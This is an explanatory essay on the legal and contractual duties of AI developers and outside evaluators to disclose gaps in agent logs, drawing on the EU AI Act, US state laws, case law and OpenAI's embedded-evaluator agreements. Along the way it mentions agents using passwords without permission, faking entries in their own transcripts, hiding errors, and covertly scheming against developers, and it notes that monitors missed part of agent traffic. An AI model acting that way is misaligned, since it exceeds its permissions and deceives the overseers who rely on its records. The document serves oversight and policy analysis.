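The problem should be easier to manage for AI logs than for most business risks. Transcripts are long, but the facts that affect how to read them are often short. "We failed to record 5,000 of 50,000 runs, mostly long ones, and we do not know why" fits on one line. A requester could insist on a brief covering note with such facts, and treat anything that appeared only in the attachments as undisclosed.

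### Who would enforce the duty

Enforcement is the hardest question for supporters of the duty, because the older regimes depend on sanctions that AI requesters mostly lack. Insurers can enforce the duty themselves, since a claim gives them a reason to examine the risk and a breach may give them grounds to resist paying. The NRC regulates companies that cannot operate without its license. A financial auditor can disclaim an opinion, which hurts because the law requires many companies to have their accounts audited. An AI developer that voluntarily invited an auditor might lose little more than good publicity by breaching the duty.

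Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the American board that oversees financial audit firms, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. That would help against careless auditors but would not directly punish a developer that had kept quiet. Their proposal that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for uses such as health and defense, might do more. A developer that needed a clean audit to win a defense contract could lose the contract if the auditor disclaimed an opinion.

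Criminal penalties would add pressure, although they might also make developers more reluctant to share records voluntarily. They are also difficult to apply. The duty is justified because requesters cannot detect gaps in the records, but for the same reason they cannot detect a developer's failure to disclose those gaps. Section 418 helps somewhat by making directors answer for a formal statement, which gives them reason to ask questions before approving it. If the truth comes out later, prosecutors can point to what the board approved. But something still has to reveal the truth, such as a leak, a second investigation or a test like the one METR and Redwood ran on OpenAI's first transcripts.

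## The case for a duty to answer official requests accurately

A developer breaches a duty to volunteer information by staying silent, which is hard for outsiders to notice. A duty to answer official requests accurately reduces this problem because an official body asks a question first. The developer must answer correctly and completely but need not offer anything else. An official who later doubts the answer can compare it with the question and the records.

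### Why a question helps

Suppose a regulator questions the developer that ran its coding agent 50,000 times and failed to record 5,000 of the runs. The regulator asks how many runs took place, how many transcripts the developer holds, and how it chose the ones it is sending. The honest answers are 50,000, 45,000 and "we are sending all of them". If the developer claims there were only 45,000 runs, the regulator can prove this false from the charges for computing time, without having to argue about whether a prudent auditor would have cared about the gap.

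An official's question also gives the developer fair notice of what it must disclose. An engineer who can't judge which logging faults are material can still answer "how many runs did you fail to record?" UK consumer insurance already works this way, in that applicants must take care to answer the insurer's questions accurately but don't have to work out which other facts are material. Notice matters more as penalties rise, since it is hard to justify fining a company hundreds of millions of euros for misjudging what an official would want to know.

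A defined request also exposes fewer secrets. Safety records can contain customers' conversations, the design of unreleased models and descriptions of unfixed security weaknesses. Disclosing records in bulk would spread this information more widely and create more copies that someone could steal or leak. If officials must specify what they need and why, the developer can send only what they need and challenge a request that is too broad.

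The obvious weakness of this duty is that the regulator might ask a poor question. If it had asked only for "all transcripts from April to June", it would have received 45,000 transcripts and might not have been told about the missing runs. Supporters can reply that regulators should use a standard list of questions. The six material facts from the Hugging Face investigation would make six good questions, and answering them all would disclose most of what a duty to volunteer would cover. The reply is less convincing for new kinds of fault. Before July 2026, for example, few regulators would have thought to ask whether agents had faked entries in their own transcripts.

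### Requests to makers of general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on official requests. One set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The European Commission's AI Office oversees these rules. Another set covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used for purposes such as hiring.

Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In its guide *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes those formal powers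 as a sequence that starts with requests for information.

Article 91 governs these requests. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to prepare, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. Each request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- what information the Commission requires;
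- the deadline;
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

These requirements give the developer the notice that supporters of this view want. They also leave the Commission considerable freedom, because "any additional information" could include the number of runs the developer failed to record, if the Commission needed it to assess compliance. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they send.

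Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can fine negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, so a company lawyer who never asked the engineers about missing logs might not have much of a defense. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

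Article 101 leaves some doubt about whether a developer can be fined for inaccurate informal answers. It allows a fine when a developer fails to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A court might apply the second part to anything a developer tells the Commission, including in a compliance dialogue, or only to replies to formal requests. The narrower reading seems more natural, because Article 91 requires the Commission to warn the developer about the fines in a formal request but not in a dialogue. A regulator that wants to rely on an informal answer would therefore be safer repeating the question in a formal request.

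The Commission soon used its new powers. On August 26, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This was its first regulatory move under the Act, and it followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The powers also apply to companies based abroad. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that they cover anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, and that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request.

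### Testing the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either because the answers are insufficient or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. As with its questions, it must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines when it requests access, but it must also give reasons.

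Under a regulation that came into force on August 10, 2026, access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the computers that host it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It can include every level of access the developer's own staff have. The developer must not impose technical or other restrictions that substantially hinder a proper evaluation.

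In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not query the internal model behind most of the agents, and they had no power to demand access. The Commission might have been able to demand it, although it is less clear that the Act covers a model that a company has used only internally. Access to a model also can't replace a missing record, because an agent that is rerun may behave differently from how it did in July.

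The regulation allows the Commission to ask a developer to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes sense, because a developer that could see which tests the Commission was running might guess what the Commission suspected. But switching off the logging would leave the developer without its own record of the tests if the two sides later disagreed about the results.

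In formal proceedings, the regulation also lets the Commission require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version that is still readable, and briefly describe each item it has removed. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may assume that the information is not confidential. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate with OpenAI over how to describe redactions to readers.

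A developer's written reply to the Commission's preliminary findings must be correct, complete and not misleading. It must also be clear and well structured, which should discourage companies from hiding a logging failure deep in a long reply. Article 91 has no similar rule about the form of an answer, though a request could specify the form. The Commission can reopen a case that it dropped because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

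### Logs from high-risk systems

Asking about logs is useful only if someone kept them, so the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin before any official asks. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The developer must then keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 19*. That period must be at least six months unless EU or national law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Organizations that use the systems must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the summary of Article 26(6) in the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

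An authority can obtain the logs by making a reasoned request to the developer. But under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, the developer must give access only to logs "under their control". If a hospital runs a diagnostic system on its own computers, for instance, the developer may have no logs to provide and can truthfully say so. The authority must then know to ask the hospital.

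These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, delayed them until December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU published it on July 24, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

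### Requests about AI systems

The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain AI systems, including most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can seek information about these systems in two ways.

A developer does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading, and the Office must tell it about the possible fines. If the Office requests information by decision, the developer must reply, and the Office must also warn it about fines for incomplete information. The warning for simple requests does not mention incomplete information, which suggests that a developer may answer part of a voluntary question without penalty. However, the article on fines also allows a fine for incomplete information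 "in reply to a request", without distinguishing simple requests from decisions. An official who needs a full answer should probably use a decision.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide that predates the Omnibus, gives the maximum fine for a bad answer under Article 99(5) as €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus kept those figures but applies the lower amount to companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. Ignoring a decision carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover under Article 99(4), so a large developer would risk a smaller fine by sending a bad answer than by sending none. The Office can reduce this advantage by imposing daily penalties until the developer complies with the decision.

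The Office can also inspect a developer's premises, copy its records and question its staff. Questioning staff is valuable because an engineer may mention a fault that nobody thought to ask about in writing. If the developer won't give correct or complete answers during an inspection ordered by a decision, the Office can again impose daily penalties.

Deletion is a different problem, because a developer might destroy records while an official is still drafting the request. The Omnibus allows the Office to order a developer to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, but the Office has to know enough to issue the order in time. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 includes a matching power for general-purpose models. A separate preservation order, or a voluntary promise to keep the logs, would have to fill that gap.

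### After a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident without waiting for an official request. The developer usually has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report to meet the deadline and follow it with a complete one.

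The developer must then investigate. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. Suppose a hiring system has rejected every applicant over 50, and its engineers want to retrain it to see whether the fault disappears. They would have to tell the authorities first, because the original fault may be impossible to reproduce afterwards, but the rule would not require them to get permission. The rule covers changes to the system and does not mention its logs, so the developer could comply and still let the logs expire under its normal retention period, unless another duty required it to keep them.

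According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the article began to apply on August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027, so the article will probably have little effect before then.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, governs what developers of the most powerful models publish and report. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not misrepresent whether they follow it.

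A developer can redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator with access under another law could therefore find out later what was removed. SB 53 does not give officials the power to demand the logs behind a published document.

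Developers usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly, but they don't have to say how many of the relevant transcripts survive. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the Act.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and banned knowing omissions that made the required documents materially misleading. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's. The final version takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to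 report an incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on the people who check AI systems. SB 813 proposed private bodies, approved by the state, that would certify models. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would be a way to oversee auditors rather than the developers they check, like the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose.

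### When silence is unlawful

A developer with no duty to volunteer information can still break the law by saying something misleading. Lawyers distinguish a pure omission, which is saying nothing about a subject, from a half-truth, which is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

The US Supreme Court applied this distinction in Macquarie v. Moab (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulfur type that an international rule was about to restrict ships from using. An investor, Moab Partners, sued for securities fraud because the company had not disclosed this threat to its business. The Court held that a pure omission could not support a claim under the part of the fraud rule at issue, even if SEC regulations required the disclosure. Moab had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still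 enforce its own disclosure requirements, so the company's silence may be unlawful even where investors can't sue over it under that part of the rule.

Under 18 USC 1001, a person who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government, or conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", can usually be imprisoned for up to five years. In United States v. Safavian (2008), prosecutors used the concealment provision against a federal official who had asked ethics staff whether he could join a lobbyist on a golf trip. They argued that once he began speaking to the government, he had to disclose every relevant fact.

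The appeals court rejected that argument and reversed his convictions for concealment. It found that concealing a fact is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it, which might come from a statute, a regulation or a government form. Vague ethical standards were not enough, partly because people need fair notice of what the law forbids. The judges also observed that lawyers commonly advise clients to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing. The decision supports the second view's claim about notice. Under the same reasoning, though, a federal agency could create the duty that was missing in Safavian by using a form that requires developers to list known gaps in their logs.

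In the example of the 50,000 runs, a developer that sent a federal agency its 45,000 transcripts with the note "these are all the transcripts we hold" would probably not commit concealment under Safavian, unless some other rule required it to mention the missing runs. If the developer wrote that the agent had used a password without permission in 0.1% of its runs, that claim would include the 5,000 runs that nobody had recorded. Prosecutors could charge the developer with making a false statement if they could prove that it knew the claim was false and that the falsehood was material.

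California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk can also apply to a half-truth, but it gives no general remedy for silence. The EU's wording is broader because it covers "incomplete" answers, including accurate ones that omit something the Commission asked for. But completeness depends on the question. If the Commission asks only for the transcripts the developer holds, sending all 45,000 may be a complete answer, and the Commission would have to show that sending them without an explanation was misleading.

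| Law | Duty | Trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Give the Commission correct, complete information that does not mislead | A request to the maker of a general-purpose model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 101 | Give access to the model | A request for access in order to evaluate it | The same |
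| EU AI Act, Articles 75a, 75c and 99 | Answer the AI Office accurately, and keep records if it orders this | A simple request, a decision or an order to keep records | For a bad answer, generally 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher; for ignoring a decision or order, 3% or €15 million, plus daily penalties in some cases |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26(6) | Make high-risk systems able to log events, keep the logs for at least six months, and give authorities access | Supplying or using a high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028; access requires a reasoned request | Generally 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
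| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report the incident, and inform authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later work on its causes | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Set by each member state, or generally 3% or €15 million where the AI Office supervises |
| California SB 53 | Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, describe redactions, keep the unredacted information for five years, and report incidents | Making a statement, publishing a required document, or a critical safety incident | $1 million per violation |
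| New York RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 | Report incidents within 72 hours | A safety incident, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

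## The case for agreeing access by contract and publishing its limits

Unlike the European Commission, which can fine a developer that refuses to answer its questions, a nonprofit evaluator gets access only if the developer agrees. On the third view, this is acceptable, at least for now. Nobody has settled what an outside evaluator should be able to see inside an AI company, so the two sides should negotiate access for each assessment, and the evaluator should be free to tell the public what it could not see.

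Suppose the developer failed to record 5,000 of its coding agent's 50,000 runs. It offers an evaluator the other 45,000 transcripts, but not the bills for computing time. The evaluator could write, "We read 45,000 transcripts and could not check how many runs took place." Readers would then know not to treat the 0.1% rate of unauthorized password use as the rate for all runs, even though the developer had volunteered nothing. But an evaluator can report only the limits it notices, and one that mistook the 45,000 transcripts for the full set would not know to include this warning.

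### Why the two sides accept negotiated terms

OpenAI's main argument is that embedded evaluations have no standards to follow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the company said this in November and expected to help establish best practices as it worked with evaluators. The argument is partly true. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which claim they are testing and show that the result is valid, but it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. Most of the embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November are about misalignment.

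The kind of access outsiders need also depends on the question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI ran experiments to find out how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it. Few outsiders had the computers or expertise to repeat the experiments, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers needed a detailed account of the experiments more than access to OpenAI's systems.

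OpenAI also wants to protect its secrets, so it requires outside assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and applies stricter security when they need deeper access. The Straits Times reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR alone has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the companies have some reason to worry even if every evaluator is honest.

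Evaluators accept negotiated terms because they can learn some things only from inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It points out that a model might do this during internal use, long before release, and that the danger depends partly on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't examine those controls.

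A small assessment may also lead to a larger one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the nonprofit's six-week agreement a first step and says both sides intend to follow it with a more complete assessment and deeper access in early 2027. But evaluators know their names could be attached to a weak assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

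### How much an evaluator could say before

The right to disclose limits is a larger concession than it may seem. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts define confidential information to include the terms of the agreement and the outputs of OpenAI's unreleased models. Testers had to submit their publications to OpenAI for written approval. Under those terms, an evaluator would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what the contract barred it from disclosing.

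OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that METR and Apollo had both published reports after such reviews, so the arrangement did not stop evaluators from publishing. But if an approved report did not mention a limit on access, readers could not easily tell whether the evaluator had chosen to leave it out or had no right to disclose it.

One of the excerpts lets a tester disclose confidential information if the law or a court order requires it. The tester must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A litigant might therefore obtain a tester's unpublished findings, but would first need to know they existed.

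### The summer monitoring pilot

METR and Redwood Research embedded two researchers at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to study how the company monitored its own agents. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and that they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

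The terms for publication were much tighter. The public got only a summary of the 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, as they could in some of their earlier work. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying a CNBC report, the evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system and expected future evaluations to be more open.

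Even so, the public learned of the evaluators' estimate, reported by CNA, that OpenAI's system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of what its more powerful agents did internally. If those agents sent a million messages in a week, about 60,000 to 250,000 of them could not have set off an alert.

The width of the range is harder to interpret. The evaluators might have lacked the data for a closer estimate, which would call for better measurement, or coverage might have varied between parts of the company, which would call for better monitoring. If OpenAI had redacted the explanation from the summary, METR and Redwood could not have told readers so without its permission. The terms may have been reasonable for a trial of working methods, but they are poorly suited to producing evidence that a court or regulator can use.

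### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. It said the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training.

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

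- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is especially sensitive to missing records, because a single attempt in an unrecorded run would make it false, however many clean transcripts Apollo had read. If OpenAI's monitoring still missed as much traffic as it did in July, Apollo could not confirm the claim from the alerts alone. It would need to know whether transcripts of the unmonitored runs existed and whether it could search them.

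Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December, to find out how well they detect behavior such as deception. Its staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

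METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR also plan another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

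Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behavior. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. This looks much like contract work to thezvi, who also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a regulator would have less reason to treat it as an independent check on OpenAI.

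The table compares the summer pilot with the Apollo and Transluce agreements.

| Term | Summer pilot | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Records open to the evaluator | Internal code and documentation | Code, datasets, training results and model checkpoints relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
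| Control over staff contact | Access to some technical staff, with OpenAI employees accompanying the evaluators on site | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI approves the researchers who provide context |
| Redaction rights | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
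| Right to disclose limits | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | Apollo can describe its conditions, the effects of redactions, and refusals to attest | Transluce can report refused requests and say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

### Apollo's right to explain what is missing

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency". Even when Apollo cannot publish a piece of evidence, it can tell readers that its access had limits and how those limits affected its conclusions.

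OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them. For instance, Apollo might find that a model hid errors from its developer in 40 training runs. If OpenAI redacted the transcripts, Apollo could still publish its conclusion and warn readers that they could not check its interpretation of the model's behavior.

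A similar rule governs what Apollo receives. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch, OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information might look bad. That promise will be difficult to enforce, since almost any transcript from an unreleased model might reveal something useful to a rival, and Apollo would have to show that OpenAI's stated reason was not the real one. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a restriction is more useful, because it applies whatever OpenAI's motive was.

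A separate rule covers what employees say in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells one of Apollo's evaluators that the logging software failed on 5,000 runs. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by comparing the transcripts with the bills for computing time. Otherwise, Apollo must leave the engineer's statement out, but it can say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

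The rule is sensible because the engineer may have misremembered the number or repeated a rumor, and an attestation gives the company a chance to check. It also gives readers a statement that OpenAI, rather than one engineer, is responsible for. A refusal does not prove that the engineer was right, because OpenAI may be unable to confirm the number or may consider it secret.

The public learns more from a refusal if Apollo can say what the refused statement was about. If Apollo wrote "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about missing transcripts", readers would know that any rate in the report might be wrong. They would learn almost nothing if Apollo could write only that "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement".

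Apollo's attestations also cover less than the letter that financial auditors collect, in which managers confirm that they have supplied all relevant information. That letter can cover faults the auditor has never heard of, whereas Apollo can seek an attestation about the missing runs only after someone mentions them. The limits on staff contact make that less likely. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An engineer nervous about admitting that the logs had failed might not approach them.

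### What Transluce can disclose

Transluce has a more concrete right when OpenAI refuses it access. It can request further records as the work proceeds, and it says it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses a request for a particular month's transcripts, readers can learn which month is missing. This is close to the disclosure that the contract view depends on, because it identifies both the limit and its effect.

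The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% from a more advanced model it uses only internally. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second. It could say that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, and careful readers would hesitate to apply the 90% figure to newer models, but they still would not know how much worse the tests had performed.

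The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to it. Because the committee oversees the company, it can act on what the public cannot see, though outsiders have to trust it to do so.

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 gives evaluators a common way to report the conditions they worked under, so a developer can't cite a lack of standards as a reason to keep those conditions secret. This holds even though OpenAI may be right that nobody has agreed how much access an embedded evaluator should have.

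### Whether OpenAI delivered the access it promised

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that level of access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another.

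Conversations and messages matter because they can reveal faults that an evaluator did not know to look for. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An engineer might complain to a colleague on Slack that half of Tuesday's logs are missing, but never file a report. An evaluator with access only to the logs would probably not notice the gap, and so could not use its right to disclose it.

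The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what investigators examine. It also criticized OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. In October, METR had said that people experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. thezvi separately objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

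Some of the strongest criticism came from former staff. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, was its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

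OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

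The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Even Transluce says its own access is not comparable. The lack of standards does not excuse the shortfall, because Altman's promise can be measured against what an employee can see. OpenAI has a better case for limiting the scope of particular assessments. METR can search one training run for misbehavior without reading the whole company's messages, and a narrow scope may let it study the run more thoroughly. The same limits would be much harder to defend in an assessment of whether managers had ignored a warning.

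The contract view also depends on evaluators being able to bargain. An evaluator that rejects poor terms may get no access, and the developer can invite someone else. Publishing the terms helps a little, because a developer gains less credit from an assessment if everyone can see how restricted it was. This works only if readers pay attention to the restrictions as well as the findings.

### What the White House Accord adds

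On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the November assessments support its commitments under the Accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

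The Accord adds a public commitment that covers Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. But it calls for an independent assessment of safety controls, which is less demanding than employee-like access. A company could plausibly comply by inviting an evaluator for six weeks and choosing which staff the evaluator could speak to. thezvi thinks OpenAI's agreements may well satisfy the Accord, and sees the company's decision to cite it without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge as a sign of retreat. An auditor working under the Accord would still have to negotiate which records it could see and what it could say about the rest.

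## What the party seeking access should disclose

When an evaluator seeks access to a developer's records, the developer may not know who funds the evaluator, how well it protects its computers or what it plans to publish. Before handing over transcripts full of customers' code, the developer needs to judge whether the evaluator has a good reason to see them, whether fewer would be enough, whether the copies will be safe, and whether the evaluator has a stake in the findings.

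Worries about leaks are reasonable. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators could unintentionally carry secrets to rivals, and that leaked details of a model's safeguards could help attackers. They think leaks are unlikely and that the risk can probably be managed with ordinary precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically and rules that restrict evaluators to the information their task requires. But a developer can't set those restrictions until it knows what the task is.

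Stating the purpose also helps the requester. The developer often can't tell whether a gap in its records matters unless it knows what the requester wants to find out, so a requester who keeps the purpose secret gives the developer a fair excuse for not mentioning the gap.

### What to put in the request

If an auditor wants to find out how often a developer's coding agent used a password without permission, the auditor could fit most of what the developer needs to know on one page.

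| What to state | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "We want to estimate how often the agent used a password without permission." | The developer can work out which faults in its records are material. |
| Records sought | All transcripts from April to June, and the total number of runs | The developer can challenge anything unnecessary and say what is missing. |
| Funding and conflicts | A rival developer provided a fifth of the auditor's income last year. | The developer and the public can judge the risk of bias or leaks. |
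| Tools | Another company's AI model will read the transcripts on that company's servers. | Customers' data would leave the developer's control, and the model may misread it. |
| Storage and deletion | The auditor will encrypt its copies and delete them 90 days after reporting. | The developer can judge how long a thief would have to steal them. |
| Publication plans | The auditor will publish in September, after giving the developer two weeks to check for secrets. | The two sides can settle disputes about redaction before the deadline. |
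| Risks to the records | The search software can write to the log store and might change file dates. | The developer can make a protected copy first. |

An inspection can destroy data. Requesters may overlook this risk because they think of themselves as only reading the records.

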